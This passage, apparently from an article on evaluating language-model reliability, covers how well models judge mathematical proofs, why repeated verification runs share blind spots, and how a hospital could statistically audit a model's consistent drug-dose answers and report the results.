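| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote almost three times as many correct proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but its acceptance of a proof was no better evidence that the proof was correct. The models also sometimes rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but it both rejected the proof and soundly explained the flaw in 55%.

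The test is harder than everyday use, because Kong and colleagues removed easy-to-judge proofs and kept plausible ones on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. Newer models also do fairly well on other material. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 85% accuracy over correct and incorrect Olympiad proofs that people had graded.

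Training on verified examples can improve a judge considerably. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced such examples without human markers by having Claude models write proofs in which every sentence was paired with a matching line of Lean. Lean showed where each proof first failed, and a second model call discarded syntax failures. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the sentences and labels alone. The share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model to solve problems raised its success rate at solving them from 30.0% to 47.5% but left its score as a judge almost unchanged, at 48.3%.

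The gain was smaller on proofs from other sources. On the human-graded Olympiad proofs, the judge's average accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. When it picked one of 16 attempts at a problem, it chose a correct proof 36% of the time, compared with 32% for a random pick.

Four leading models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in the test. Their error rates ranged from 20% to 28%, so if their mistakes were independent, we would expect all four to be wrong on fewer than one proof. But some of the 26 may reflect mistakes in the test's own labels. In an audit of the two most common types of mathematical error, another model judged that 26 of 60 supposedly wrong steps were sound.

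Kong and colleagues trained their judge on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and ran it eight times on every new proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. This works well if each run has a fair chance of noticing an error. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance per run of accepting each flawed proof in one group, which makes up 90% of all flawed proofs, and always accepts the other 10%. One run lets through 28% of the flawed proofs, and eight runs let through 10%. If every flawed proof had the same 28% chance of being accepted on each run, eight runs would let through 0.004%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls such a limit a blind-spot ceiling. More runs can't lower it, because the judge gives the same wrong verdict every time on proofs whose errors are in its blind spot.

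### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Verification takes more work than repetition, so repetition can help decide what to verify. Suppose a hospital has a model's answers to 10,000 questions about drug doses, and pharmacists have time to check the answers to 1,300. The model answered each question ten times, and its answers were consistent for 9,000 questions and inconsistent for the other 1,000. The pharmacists should start with those 1,000, where errors are probably more common.

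A second model can help decide which answers to check first. In one set of tests in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a score based on how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer had an average AUROC of 0.76 across 14 model pairs. The entropy of the first model's own output did about as well, at 0.77. Either score is good enough for choosing what to check first, but far too weak to certify an answer.

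If the pharmacists stopped there, they would miss every answer that is consistently wrong. They should use their remaining 300 checks on a random sample of the 9,000 consistent answers. The sample has to be random because checking only the answers that look doubtful would reveal little about the rest.

If all 300 are right, the bound from the section on repeated queries applies again, this time to errors instead of changes of answer:

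1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the consistent answers are wrong, or about 90 of the 9,000.

Now suppose the pharmacists find 12 errors. The estimate is 12/300 = 4%, and the usual quick formula for a 95% interval gives

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 0.04 ± 0.022

or 1.8% to 6.2%. That formula is rough when errors are few. The exact method keeps every error rate at which neither 12 or more errors nor 12 or fewer would be a surprise (a chance below 2.5%), and gives 2.1% to 6.9%. Between about 190 and 620 of the 9,000 consistent answers are therefore likely to be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the doses, but the hospital now knows it can't skip checking an answer just because the model repeats it.

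Both results apply only to questions like those in the sample, and to the same model, prompt and settings. As the medical benchmarks showed, the error rate among unanimous answers can vary widely by subject, so an audit of common drugs would not cover rare ones. A hospital that needs a 1% bound on the error rate for both common and rare drugs needs about 300 checks of each.

The bound also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 limits the true error rate to about 1.2%. If the hospital replaces the pharmacists with a model that accepts 71% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 3.4%, and the hospital can calculate that limit only if someone has measured the 71% on similar answers.

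### What to report

A report of a consistency test should state:

- the model, its version and the dates of the test
- the temperature, the number of samples, and whether each came from a new conversation without cached replies
- the source of the questions, and whether each has a single right answer
- the wordings, option orders and languages
- the rule for deciding that two answers match, and the threshold for calling an answer consistent
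- the treatment of refusals and "I don't know"
- any training of the model on agreement, or the fact that this is unknown
- the share of consistent answers, separately for each kind of question
- the number of consistent answers in a random audit, the number of errors and the interval
- the method of verification and its own error rates, if anyone has measured them

The hospital could then report that the model gave the same answer ten times to 9,000 of 10,000 questions about drug doses, and that pharmacists checked a random 300 of those 9,000 answers and found 12 wrong. That puts the error rate among consistent answers between 2% and 7%.
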